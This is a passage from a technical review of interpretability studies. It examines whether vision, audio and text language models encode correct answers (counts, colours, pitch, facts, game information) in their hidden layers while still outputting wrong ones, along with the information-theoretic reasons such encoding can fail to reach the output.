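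These figures come from one probe per layer, which divides its probability among the counts from one to nine. Zhou and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the true count and the familiar count across layers. Unlike separate probes for the ground truth and the output, this method compares both answers within one probability distribution, computed from the same picture with the same weights. But it produces only one accuracy curve, so the ground truth and the output don't have separate peaks to compare.

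The change in the probe readings for the ostrich, from three legs to two, is harder to interpret because the probes were trained only on photographs that the model had counted correctly. In those photographs the true count and the model's answer were the same, so a middle-layer probe might rely on features of the picture and a late-layer probe on features of the coming answer. The reading would then change from three to two even if the last hidden state still contained the true count.

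Some of the early hits may also be probe errors. An animal with an extra leg has one more leg than the familiar count, so a probe that is off by one can give the true count by accident. The 90% accuracy threshold doesn't rule this out, because it applies to ordinary photographs. Zhou and colleagues could measure this by checking how often their probes gave more than 50% probability to a count that was neither true nor familiar.

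Another study, which did not rely on altered animals, found that models often encoded the correct information when they answered wrongly. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used more than 6,000 images to trace objects and their attributes, such as colour or material, through two models. They estimate that LLaVA-1.6-7B encoded but did not use the evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of its errors, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 70.0%. After allowing for imperfect probes, they put the lower bounds at 77.5% and 61.0%.

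The gap between what a probe can find and what the model answers also appears in a larger, newer model. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) trained a probe to count the differently coloured parts of generated 3D objects from the vectors that Qwen3.5-27B's vision components pass to its language model. The probe got the counts exactly right for 65.0% of the test objects, far more often than the models studied did in their answers. Since these vectors are the input to the language model's first layer, the result doesn't show whether probe accuracy peaks in a later layer.

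The gap can be very wide with sound. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) joined two recordings of the same speaker and asked models which part was higher in pitch. Google's Gemma-4 12B was right 49.4% of the time, which is no better than chance, while a probe at layer 4 was right 97.9% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was right 54.3% of the time, and a probe at its layer 2 was right 88.0% of the time. On every task that Peng and colleagues probed, the probe at the best layer was more accurate than the model's own answers, and for most tasks that layer was an early one.

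Peng and colleagues simplified the pitch probe's task, however, by specifying where each part began and ended, averaging the hidden states within each part, and giving the probe the difference between the two averages. The model's layer 4 evidently contains pitch information, but the comparison between the two parts happened outside the model.

Probe accuracy after the early peak varies with the property. In Gemma-4 12B, probes for the speaker's gender, accent and emotion all got worse between layers 10 and 25. A probe for which word the speaker had drawn out still scored 96.2% at the last layer, although the model answered that question correctly only 37.1% of the time (chance is 25%). A model can therefore answer incorrectly whether the information becomes harder to decode or stays easy to decode. Peng and colleagues didn't train output probes, so their curves can't show whether the wrong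 answers became decodable later.

### Early correct answers that the method can produce by itself

Some logit lens experiments find the correct answer in a model's middle layers for most of its errors, but the way researchers select those errors can create part of the effect. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested three audio models on recordings of voices and animals. For the recordings that a model misidentified, the lens's accuracy peaked at some layer and then dropped sharply.

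Accuracy must drop to zero at the last layer, because the lens returns the model's own answer there and this group contains only recordings the model answered wrongly. The rise before the drop can also be misleading. For a speaker's gender, the lens had only two labels to choose from, so a middle layer that carried no information could still score around 50%. The height of the peak above chance is informative, but the fall after it doesn't show whether later layers degrade the information.

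A similar problem affects a much stronger claim. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, asked three vision language models whether a named object was in a picture, using a benchmark called POPE. He counted an answer as encoded if the logit lens ranked it first in at least one layer of a chosen window, such as layers 12 to 24 of the 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. By this definition, the models had encoded the correct answer in most of their errors:

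| Model | Errors with the correct answer encoded |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.5% |

These rates depend almost entirely on which wrong answer the model gave. The lens found the correct answer in 95% to 100% of cases where the model wrongly answered "no", but in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". A model whose middle layers favoured "yes" for every picture would produce the same pattern. For LLaVA, 148 of the 200 errors (74%) were wrong "no" answers, almost exactly the share of errors in which the lens found the correct answer.

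One of Zhang's interventions, adding the lens's scores from LLaVA's layer 12 to the model's final scores, fits this explanation. It changed wrong "no" answers to "yes" in 122 of the 142 cases where the lens had found "yes", but also in six of the seven where it hadn't. It corrected none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. Running the lens on pictures where the model correctly says "no" would test the explanation directly. If "yes" ranks first there too, the middle layers default to "yes" and probably aren't detecting the object.

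Zhang also tested whether the encoded answer affects the output, using activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. He replaced a state in a run that ended in an error with the state from a run that the model got right. The questions in the two runs always had opposite correct answers. The patch almost never corrected the error. It did so in 0 out of 50 cases for LLaVA, 0 out of 44 for Qwen, and at best 1 out of 50 for InternVL3.

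Zhang concludes that the encoded answer doesn't drive the prediction, but the patching experiment was unlikely to correct errors even if it did. Suppose the object is present and the model wrongly answers "no". The hidden state copied into that run must come from a picture where "no" is correct and the model answers "no". It therefore encodes the answer the model was already going to give, so copying it shouldn't change the answer to "yes", whether or not the original encoded "yes" mattered. The one clear exception was an attention head in layer 20 of InternVL3, where patching corrected 26% of the errors in one sample, although that head didn't carry a readable "yes" or "no".

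### Whether stronger encoding leads to correct answers

If models make mistakes because they fail to encode part of the picture, the correct answer should be harder to decode when they answer wrongly than when they answer correctly. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, using ten models of about 7 to 72 billion parameters and 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana.

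For each picture, the study compared the model's hidden states for the recoloured version, such as a blue banana, with those for the ordinary version, such as a yellow one. The distance between the two states at a given layer measures how strongly that layer encodes the change of colour. The study divided the average distance in cases where the model favoured the visible colour by the average in cases where it favoured the usual one. A ratio well above 1 would mean that the model encoded the change more weakly when it made an error. The ratios ranged from 0.81 to 1.20, and in six of the ten models the two groups were statistically indistinguishable.

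Distance reflects any difference between the two pictures, not only colour, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also trained linear probes for colour in seven of the models. The probes already had an AUROC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the layers. Their average confidence in the visible colour differed by less than 0.03 between the models' correct and incorrect answers. Across 3,451 combinations of model and picture, the strength of encoding was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model answered correctly (AUROC 0.528).

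This makes it unlikely that weak encoding causes most of these errors. If "blue" is equally decodable when the model says "blue" and when it says "yellow", the presence of that encoding can't explain why the answers differ.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on the final competition between the colours. Across the seven smaller models, the gap between the two colours' final logits correlated with the success rate at 0.847. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they defined success as the visible colour having the higher final logit, so a model with a large average gap in favour of that colour will almost inevitably succeed more often.

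The logit lens showed a different order of events from the ostrich example. On average, the usual colour led at first, and the visible colour, which was the correct answer, typically overtook it between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. These averages include the successes, which made up 58% to 96% of the pictures, and the errors alone might look different. But the distance between the hidden states grew all the way to the last layer, so there was no sign that later layers erased the difference between a blue banana and a yellow one.

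Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used patching to test where a model stored the colour. They ran the model on the blue banana and copied in hidden states from the yellow one, at a layer near the point where the colours crossed over. Replacing only the state at the last position changed the answer to "yellow" in 0% to 1% of cases. Replacing the states at all positions did so in 60% to 84%, which isn't surprising because it comes close to swapping the pictures. The contrast suggests that the model was still drawing the colour from the image positions at that layer.

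Zhou and colleagues found something similar with 197 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. They copied the last position's state from the altered picture's run into the ordinary picture's run and measured how far the scores moved towards the altered count. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, copying the state after the last layer, which reproduces the altered picture's result, moved the scores by 0.301 logits. Copying it at layer 26 moved them by only 0.067, and at layer 27 by 0.223.

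Where a model stores the count also affects how early a probe or lens can find it. *Counting Circuits* (2026) used patching in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that information about the count stays mostly at the image positions before layer 15 and moves into the text between layers 15 and 22. With the logit lens, the correct number entered the top ten candidates between layers 19 and 26 and ranked first only in the last two layers. In the same model, however, Zhou and colleagues' trained probes often favoured the true count at an intermediate layer. The claim that the correct count appears "early" in this model therefore depends on using a trained probe.

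### Wrong answers that appear early

The answer a model gives sometimes forms before the late layers. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens on Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni with 73 sound clips to find the depth at which the wrong answer first took the lead. The median depth was 12% of the way through the layers. By 20% of the way, 58.9% of the wrong answers had taken the lead, and 84.9% had done so before the output layer. Most then stayed in the lead to the end.

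These errors differ from the miscounted pictures because the model had little evidence for the correct answer to begin with. It answered questions about all 73 clips correctly when it heard them, but went wrong when Fan and colleagues replaced the sound with the model's own written caption, which had left out the decisive detail. For example, the model answered "lion" after hearing a roar, but "wolf" when given the caption. With the caption, the earlier layers did not encode "lion", so the later layers had no correct answer to override.

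Fan and colleagues also warn that the logit lens is noisy in early layers, and some of the early leads may be default guesses that happened to match the final answer. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a late output peak as a general rule. A late peak may be typical of errors where the correct evidence competes with a familiar answer, but much less typical of errors where the evidence is missing.

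### Which experiments compare the two peaks

Only El-Shangiti and colleagues trained separate probes for the correct answer and the model's answer at every layer. Their curves suggest that the correct count plateaus in an earlier layer than the model's answer in some models, but they did not measure the distance between the peaks. The other experiments address different questions, even where their results seem to show the same order.

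| Study | Does it compare the peaks of two probes? | What it shows about errors |
|---|---|---|
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | Yes, but with no margin of error | The correct count is often decodable |
| Zhou and colleagues | No, one probe tracks two answers | The true count often leads before the familiar one |
| Veikherman and colleagues | No | Evidence for the correct answer is decodable in most |
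| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | No | The correct colour is as decodable as in successes |
| Peng and colleagues | No, ground-truth probes only | Probes beat the model's overall accuracy, with no separate result for errors |
| Zhang | No, logit lens only | A default "yes" could explain the early correct answers |
| Yang and colleagues | No, logit lens only | The final drop follows from the choice of cases |
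| Fan and colleagues | No, logit lens only | Most wrong answers lead from an early layer |

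## Evidence from text models, including cases without the early peak

Language models also miscount in plain text. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small Llama and Qwen models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Three got it wrong. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Each "apple" was a single token, so tokenization can't explain the mistakes.

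### Counting repeated words

To look for the correct count in the hidden states, Venkatesh wrote 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the number of apples from the state at the last position. Each probe learned from 12 of the prompts and predicted the remaining one, until every prompt had served as the test. The score was

R² = 1 − Σ(*n* − *n̂*)² / Σ(*n* − *n̄*)²

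where *n* is the true number, *n̂* is the probe's prediction and *n̄* is the average number, which is 9. A perfect probe scores 1. For these lists, an R² of 0.99 means that the probe is typically off by about 0.4 apples, and an R² of 0.70 means that it is off by about 2.

| Model | Reply to ten apples | Probe's R² in the early layers | Depth at which the wrong reply locks in | Probe's R² at that depth |
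|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | above 0.99 | 87.5% | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | above 0.99 | 92.8% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 0.70–0.90 | 85.7% | 0.977 |

Venkatesh describes the count as almost perfectly decodable at every layer after the embedding. That fits the Llama models, where the score passes 0.99 at layer 1, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B the probes at layers 1 to 8 were typically off by one or two apples, and only those at later layers were precise.

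In Llama-3.2-3B, the score fell to 0.93 at the last layer. It fell further in the two models that counted ten apples correctly, to 0.86 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B. So a decline in the ground-truth curve near the end does not mean that the model is about to make a mistake. The Qwen models write 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0", so for any list of ten to fifteen apples, the last hidden state only has to produce a "1". This may be why the exact count is harder to decode from that state.

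The probes may be detecting the length of the prompt rather than the number of apples. The prompts differed only in the number of apples, so more apples always meant a longer prompt, and a probe that detected length would score just as well. Detecting length could explain how a probe succeeds after a single layer. A list of nine apples and one banana would distinguish the two explanations, because a probe that detects the number of apples should return 9 and a probe that detects length should return 10.

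Llama-3.2-1B gives the right answer when the list contains ten different words. Yet between layers 8 and 11, the probes' average error was smaller on the apple lists (0.09 to 0.25 words) than on the lists of different words (0.29 to 0.52). So a less clear encoding of the number probably isn't why the model miscounts apples. The apple lists are also more alike, which makes the probe's task easier, so the smaller error doesn't show that the model counts apples better.

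### How far apart the two answers are

Venkatesh used the logit lens, instead of an output probe, to track the model's own answer. In the three failing models, the lens showed no number until 75% to 81% of the way through the layers, and the wrong answer became fixed soon after. Much of the long gap between this point and layer 1, where a probe already succeeds, comes from using two different methods.

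Correct answers also appear late in the logit lens. When Llama-3.2-1B correctly counted ten different words, "10" took the lead only by layer 15 of 16. When it miscounted ten apples as eight, "8" took the lead at layer 14. An output probe might have found the wrong answer very early. The model's reply in these prompts depends only on the number of apples, so any layer that encodes this number contains everything needed to predict the reply.

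The lens readings alone give little sign that the correct count comes first, because the number that leads just before the final answer can stay the same when the length of the list changes. In Llama-3.2-3B, "10" led at layers 24 and 25 for a list of 10 apples, before "14" replaced it at layer 26. But "10" also led at that point when the list had 11 or 12 apples. In Llama-3.2-1B, "12" led just before the wrong answer took over, whether the list had 7 apples or 15.

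An intervention gives better evidence that the number of apples was still available late in the model. Venkatesh replaced the output of the MLP block at layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B with its average output on lists of different words. For lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples, the model had answered 14 each time, but with the replacement it answered 11, 11 and 13. One of these answers is correct and the other two are off by one. With 15 apples, the model still answered 14. In Llama-3.2-1B, setting the output of the layer 14 MLP block to zero changed some wrong answers but corrected none.

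### Facts that a model leaves unsaid

A model can encode the correct answer but give a wrong one, even if it didn't encode the correct answer earlier than the wrong one. To show that a model encodes a correct answer it doesn't give, researchers need only one layer where a probe is more accurate than the model's replies, so they don't have to track both answers across all the layers.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied unsaid answers to factual questions. They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another model mark every answer as right or wrong.

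They then compared several ways of scoring the answers. For each question, a method's score is

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

The "external" methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that the model would generate the answer, with or without an adjustment for length, or the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked about it. The "internal" method is a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it reads the question and the proposed answer. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if the internal method's average *K* is significantly higher than that of every external method.

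Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. They paired each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. The model's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, asking the model about each answer ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

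The probe did better than every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average *K* was higher than that of the best external method by 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama, and 40% on average across the three models. These differences are relative, so if the best external method scored 0.50, a gap of 57% would put the probe at about 0.79. In 7.2% of questions, on average, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave it a probability below 1%.

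Part of the gap may arise because the probe, unlike the external methods, was trained on 2,000 labelled questions. The gap also depends on how well the best external method works. Llama's gap is small largely because asking Llama whether an answer is correct worked much better than using its probability of generating that answer.

None of this shows at which layer the correct answer appeared. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe at every layer but used only the one that did best on a separate set of questions, and for their purpose it didn't matter whether that layer was early or late. Their probe was also applied to the hidden state after the correct answer had entered the text. It shows that the model's state distinguishes "Volvo Buses" from "BMW" once someone proposes them, but not that "Volvo Buses" can be found in the state from which the model goes on to write "BMW".

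### Hidden information in games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) probed hidden states from just before a model made its own choice. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information, and trained linear probes to predict five things that the prompt didn't state:

- the opponent's strategy in a repeated game with two possible moves
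- the Nash equilibrium of such a game, which is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone
- an opponent's card in a simplified form of poker
- the secret word in a party game called The Chameleon
- the identity of the one player in that game who doesn't know the word

In separate prompts, Sobotka and colleagues asked the models for the same information directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of the five cases. The exception was the secret word, for which they had no trained probe. They instead compared the hidden state with the model's own vectors for the possible words, so the result is weak evidence of what a trained probe would have found.

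They also tested whether the probes might be computing the hidden information themselves. For Llama in the repeated games, they trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt, without the language model. It did almost as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is roughly how often the opponent has made each move. It stayed near chance at predicting the Nash equilibrium and which of two types the opponent belonged to.

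The hidden states therefore contain more than a linear copy of the prompt, but they may not contain the solution. A model's layers compute many nonlinear combinations of their inputs, and a linear probe can use these to solve problems that a linear predictor can't solve from the raw numbers. Training the same probes on a model with random weights would be a stricter comparison. The probe may identify the opponent's strategy more accurately than the model's statements do only because it was trained on 2,600 games, since a predictor that didn't use the hidden states did almost as well.

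Sobotka and colleagues also calculated that the best response to the decoded strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The models failed to use available information, but that information was also in the list of past moves, so the result could occur even if the models never worked out an estimate of the strategy.

The most informative layer depended on what the probe was trained to detect. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, Sobotka and colleagues tried every tenth layer up to layer 60. They chose layer 10 for the opponent's strategy, layer 20 for the opponent's card and layer 40 for the odd player out in The Chameleon. On a measure that gives better scores to probes that learn from few examples, the opponent's type was easiest to extract at layer 40 of 80 in Llama, layer 50 of 64 in Qwen3 and layer 20 of 24 in gpt-oss. None of these last three layers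 is early, and there was no probe for the move the model was about to make, so they can't be compared with the layer where that move is easiest to extract.

### A correct word that becomes decodable late

In some tasks, the correct answer is hardest to decode in the layers where an early peak would be expected. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied what they call procedural hallucinations, in which a model fails to report something its prompt states. In one task, the prompt assigns a word such as "apple" to KEY1, assigns "banana" to KEY2, and then asks for KEY1. Filler text after each assignment repeats the wrong word 12 times. In a harder task, the prompt gives a single key three values in turn and asks for the first.

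With 256 tokens of filler at a time, Qwen2.5-3B answered the two-key question correctly in 20% of trials. Karim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct word from the hidden state at the last position, then tested them on trials where the model had wrongly named another of the roughly 50 possible words. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

| Task and filler length | Before the first layer | Middle of the model | Last layer |
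|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, 256 tokens | 1.9% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys, 512 tokens | 0.8% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| One key with three values, 256 tokens | 2.0% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One key with three values, 512 tokens | 2.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

In all four conditions, the correct word was easiest to decode at the last layer, which also produces the wrong reply. The 73.9% figure comes from about 200 error trials, so its standard error is only about 3 points. The probes had about eight training examples per word, which may have lowered all the scores but can't easily explain why the last layer scored so much higher than the middle one.

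Karim and colleagues probed only three points. Their results rule out a clear peak at the middle layer, but the true peak could lie anywhere in the second half of the model. They also didn't train an output probe, so the results don't establish whether the wrong word becomes decodable before the correct one, after it or at the same layer.

The late rise probably occurs because attention must carry the word to the last position before it can influence the reply. The word "apple" is in the prompt, so a probe at its position there could identify it before the first layer. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, Karim and colleagues copied the outputs of individual blocks in the last eight layers from runs with random filler into runs that ended in an error. The attention block at layer 33 of 36 helped most, raising the correct word's score by 3.44 logits relative to the wrong word's.

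An answer is therefore "early" only at a particular position. The number of apples in a list can affect the last position from the first layer, because attention in that layer already covers the whole list. To retrieve the word for KEY1, the model also has to find the right assignment among misleading repetitions, which seems to take most of its layers.

The correct word was also harder to decode when its selection margin was more negative. In another run of the two-key task, the average margin was −1.81 logits with 256 tokens of filler and −7.26 with 512. With the shorter filler, the correct word often scored close to the model's answer at the output, so it is less surprising that a probe could find it in the last hidden state.

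### Two probes that peak together

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) is the only one of these text studies that trained separate probes for the truth and for the model's answer, which makes it the closest counterpart in text to El-Shangiti and colleagues' work on pictures. The question was whether a mathematics problem has a solution. The problem set contained 313 solvable problems and 1,102 altered versions that lacked essential information or contradicted themselves. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1170 when asked how many licence plates have two different letters that must also be the same.

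Xiros and colleagues' ground-truth probe, which they call the knowledge probe, predicts whether a problem is solvable. Their output probe, which they call the verbalisation probe, predicts whether the model's response treats the problem as solvable. The knowledge probe classified the licence plate problem as unsolvable, while the verbalisation probe correctly predicted that the model would try to solve it.

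In most of the seven models, both probes did best in the middle-to-late layers and then levelled off or declined slightly. The best scores came at about layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. In some models the two probes had different best layers, but the differences in score were minor, and Xiros and colleagues used the same layer for both probes in each model. As with the addition probes, the correct answer was not clearly decodable at earlier layers than the model's answer.

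These probes read 20 positions spread across each response, while the probes for pictures read only the last position of the prompt. At many of those 20 positions, the model had already written part of its solution or written that something was wrong with the problem. Averaging over all 20 could hide a gap between the layers just before the response begins.

The two probes could still be detecting the same thing. The cosine similarity between their weight vectors ranged from 0.255 to 0.647 across models, where 1 would mean identical directions. The directions clearly differ but overlap, and some of the difference could come from training alone, as with the probes for pictures.

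Changing the prompt gives better evidence that the probes detect different things. When the prompt mentioned that a problem might be unsolvable, only the verbalisation probe's verdict changed in 34.6% of cases for Gemma 4 31B, and only the knowledge probe's verdict changed in 6.6%. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, though the difference was small for Llama-3.1-8B (18.9% against 17.6%). A prompt can therefore change how a model treats a problem without much changing what a probe can decode about the problem itself.

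Xiros and colleagues did find that the truth comes before the model's verdict in token order. In models that write out their reasoning, the knowledge probe was better than chance from the beginning of the text and changed little after that. The verbalisation probe started lower, improved as the text went on, and was most accurate in the final response. This is partly expected, because the prompt contains the whole problem, while the model forms its verdict as it writes.

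### How the text studies compare

| Study | Task and models | What the researchers decoded | Where decoding worked best | Does the correct answer peak first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | Counting repeated words; Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5, 1B to 7B | True count with a probe, model's answer with the logit lens | Count from layer 1 in the Llama models; wrong answer locks in at 86–93% depth | Possibly, but the methods differ |
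| Gekhman and colleagues | Factual questions; Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, 7B to 9B | Whether a proposed answer is correct | One selected layer per model, with no curve | Unknown |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Strategic games; Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, 20B to 70B | Hidden information about the game | Layers 10 to 40 of 80 in Llama for three of the targets | Unknown, as there is no output probe |
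| Karim and colleagues | Recalling a word from the prompt; Qwen2.5-3B | The correct word, on error trials | Last of three points tested | No peak at the middle layer; order unknown |
| Xiros and colleagues | Solvability of mathematics problems; seven models, 4B to 31B | The truth and the model's verdict, with separate probes | Middle-to-late layers for both | No clear gap |

Most of these are open models from 2024 and 2025 with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and their counting failures aren't representative of the strongest models of late 2026. Even in Venkatesh's experiments, Qwen2.5-3B correctly counted ten apples, which Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to do, although the larger Qwen models still answered wrongly when a banana replaced one of the apples.

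Outside researchers can't probe the hidden states of the leading closed models, so it is unknown whether those models show the same order of layers. Researchers can still compare what such a model states with what it does. Sobotka and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026. The gap between the model's estimate of its opponent and its own play largely closed in games with two possible moves, but reopened in games with three.

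## Why information can be readable in a layer and still not reach the output

Probes for the correct answer often do better in the middle of a language model than at the start. This looks puzzling, because the model receives its whole prompt before the first layer, and each later layer only transforms the output of the layer before it.

### Why depth adds no information

Information theory has a precise version of the puzzle. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*), also called Shannon information, is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces an ideal observer's uncertainty about *Y*, if the observer has unlimited time to compute. The data-processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues discuss in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), states that no function *t* can increase it:

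*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Let *H*ₗ stand for the hidden states at all positions after layer *l*, and *Y* for the correct answer. The next layer is a fixed function of *H*ₗ, so

*I*(*H*ₗ₊₁; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*H*ₗ; *Y*)

The next layer computes *H*ₗ₊₁ from *H*ₗ alone, so *H*ₗ₊₁ contains no information that *H*ₗ lacks. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) uses the same reasoning to prove that any set of layers holds no more information than its earliest layer.

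The inequality applies to all positions taken together, but most of the probes for counts and sums read only one. Before the first layer, the vector at the equals sign of "652+185=" is the same as in every other sum of that form. Attention then brings in information from the positions of the two numbers. The information at a single position can therefore increase with depth, even though the total across positions can't.

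In principle, the total information about the prompt doesn't fall across the layers either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely lead to different final hidden states at the last position in standard text models. Exceptions exist, but a model that starts from random weights and trains in the usual way has zero probability of becoming one. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two prompts with the same state. Coarse rounding of the model's numbers could break the guarantee.

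Even when Gemma is about to write the wrong answer, 737, an ideal observer could work out the prompt from the last hidden state and then do the addition correctly. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the difficulty is computing the prompt efficiently.

If we plotted the Shannon information each layer holds about the correct sum, the curve would be almost flat, with a single rise when attention first reaches the numbers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* made a similar point about BERT, an earlier language model, whose hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. When a probe's accuracy climbs over 15 layers or drops near the end, the change is mostly in how easy the answer is to decode.

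### Usable information

Xu and colleagues turn this idea into a measure. They give the example of encrypted messages from an enemy. The messages contain the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an analyst without the key learns nothing. Decrypting the messages makes them useful without adding any Shannon information.

Their measure, usable information, depends on a chosen family 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor *f* takes *x* and gives a probability to every possible *y*. The remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best predictor in the family:

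*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in 𝒱 of the average of −log *f*[*x*](*y*)

Usable information is how much lower this penalty is with *X* than without it:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | nothing) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Suppose an answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so the penalty for predicting it without the hidden state is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.15 bits, and the state contains 0.85 bits of usable information.

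When 𝒱 includes every possible function, the result is ordinary Shannon information. When 𝒱 contains only linear regressions with a fixed error size, the result is proportional to R², the score Venkatesh used for the apple lists, so those curves already measured a kind of usable information. Accuracy is a rougher measure because it doesn't reflect how confident the probe is.

Usable information can increase from layer to layer because a layer may do computation that the probe can't. Sun and colleagues' control for addition can be read this way. Probes at layer 5 could decode the digits of the two numbers but not their sum. The layers after that had no new information about the sum, but they had 10 or more further steps to compute it. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes more generally that such a transformation only makes existing information more usable, so it doesn't violate the data processing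 inequality.

The measure also explains why an answer can peak at different layers for different probes. An MLP probe may succeed several layers before a linear one, and neither result is more correct. The amount of training data also matters, so *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) includes training set size in its own measure of how easily a probe can extract information.

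A deeper layer can score lower than an earlier one and still add useful information, because it may discard one useful feature while adding another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a 2021 method for this problem, conditional probing, which trains one probe on the model's input vectors alone and another on those vectors joined to a deeper layer's states. The difference between the two probes' scores measures what the deeper layer adds. By this measure, deeper layers added more than separate probes had suggested. None of the studies that compare the correct answer with the model's own answer has used conditional probing.

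### Probe directions and readout directions

A linear probe can use whichever direction in the hidden state best predicts its labels, but the model's readout is fixed after training. Which of two tokens scores higher depends only on the part of the hidden state that lies along the difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix. A probe can therefore find information in a perpendicular direction that has no effect on which token scores higher.

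For example, a model's hidden state might consist of two numbers. The correct answer *Y* is +1 or −1, and the readout's preference for "+1" over "−1" equals the second number. A familiar answer *F*, also +1 or −1, agrees with *Y* half the time, at random.

| Layer | Hidden state | Ground-truth probe | Output probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (*Y*, 0) | 100% | 50% | No preference |
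| 2 | (*Y*, *F*) | 100% | 100% | *F* |
| 3 | (0.2*Y* + noise, *F*) | 66% | 100% | *F* |

After layer 1, the correct answer is encoded entirely on the first axis. A probe can recover it perfectly, but the readout uses only the second axis, so it gives both answers the same score. Layer 2 then writes the familiar answer on the second axis, and the model is now wrong half the time. In a real model, the correct answer would usually have some support on the second axis too, and the output would depend on which answer scored higher.

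Layer 3 shrinks the truth signal to a fifth of its size and adds interference with a standard deviation of 0.5 from unrelated features. If the interference is normally distributed, a probe now gets the sign right with probability Φ(0.2/0.5), or about 66%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The shrinking alone wouldn't matter, because a probe could multiply its weight by five.

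In the example, the truth is decodable from layer 1 and the output from layer 2, which matches the order in the central claim. The example also shows one way the ground-truth curve can fall late without causing errors. Layer 3 ruins the probe's accuracy but changes no answers, because the readout never used the first axis.

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) looked for this kind of mismatch in models that count badly. Qwen3-8B had to count how many animals of a given kind each passage mentioned. From layer 2 on, a linear probe at the last position predicted this count with an R² of at least 0.99. But the model answered correctly 13.7% of the time, even when it could choose only among the digits 1 to 9.

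Garcia then measured the cosine between the probe's weights and the readout's row for each number, ignoring the sign. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular. The cosine averaged 0.016 and didn't exceed 0.032 at any layer, while random directions gave about 0.013. A probe for the token the model was about to write reached 0.115, so directions that the readout uses can have cosines well above chance.

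The mismatch is probably real but less complete than these figures suggest. Two other ways of finding the count direction gave cosines of 0.038 and 0.040, about three times the random value. Garcia also compared the count direction with each digit's row separately, but the choice between two digits depends on the difference between their rows. The digit rows point in similar directions (their average cosine with each other is 0.735), so a count direction could have a cosine of up to about 0.09 with such a difference even if its cosine with each row is no more than 0.032 in absolute value.

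Later layers can move the information, so a mismatch at an early layer is not a fault in itself. In Qwen3-8B, later layers partly did this. At the last position, the logit lens ranked the correct number above the other numbers for 41.6% of prompts at layer 26, up from much lower rates before layer 22.

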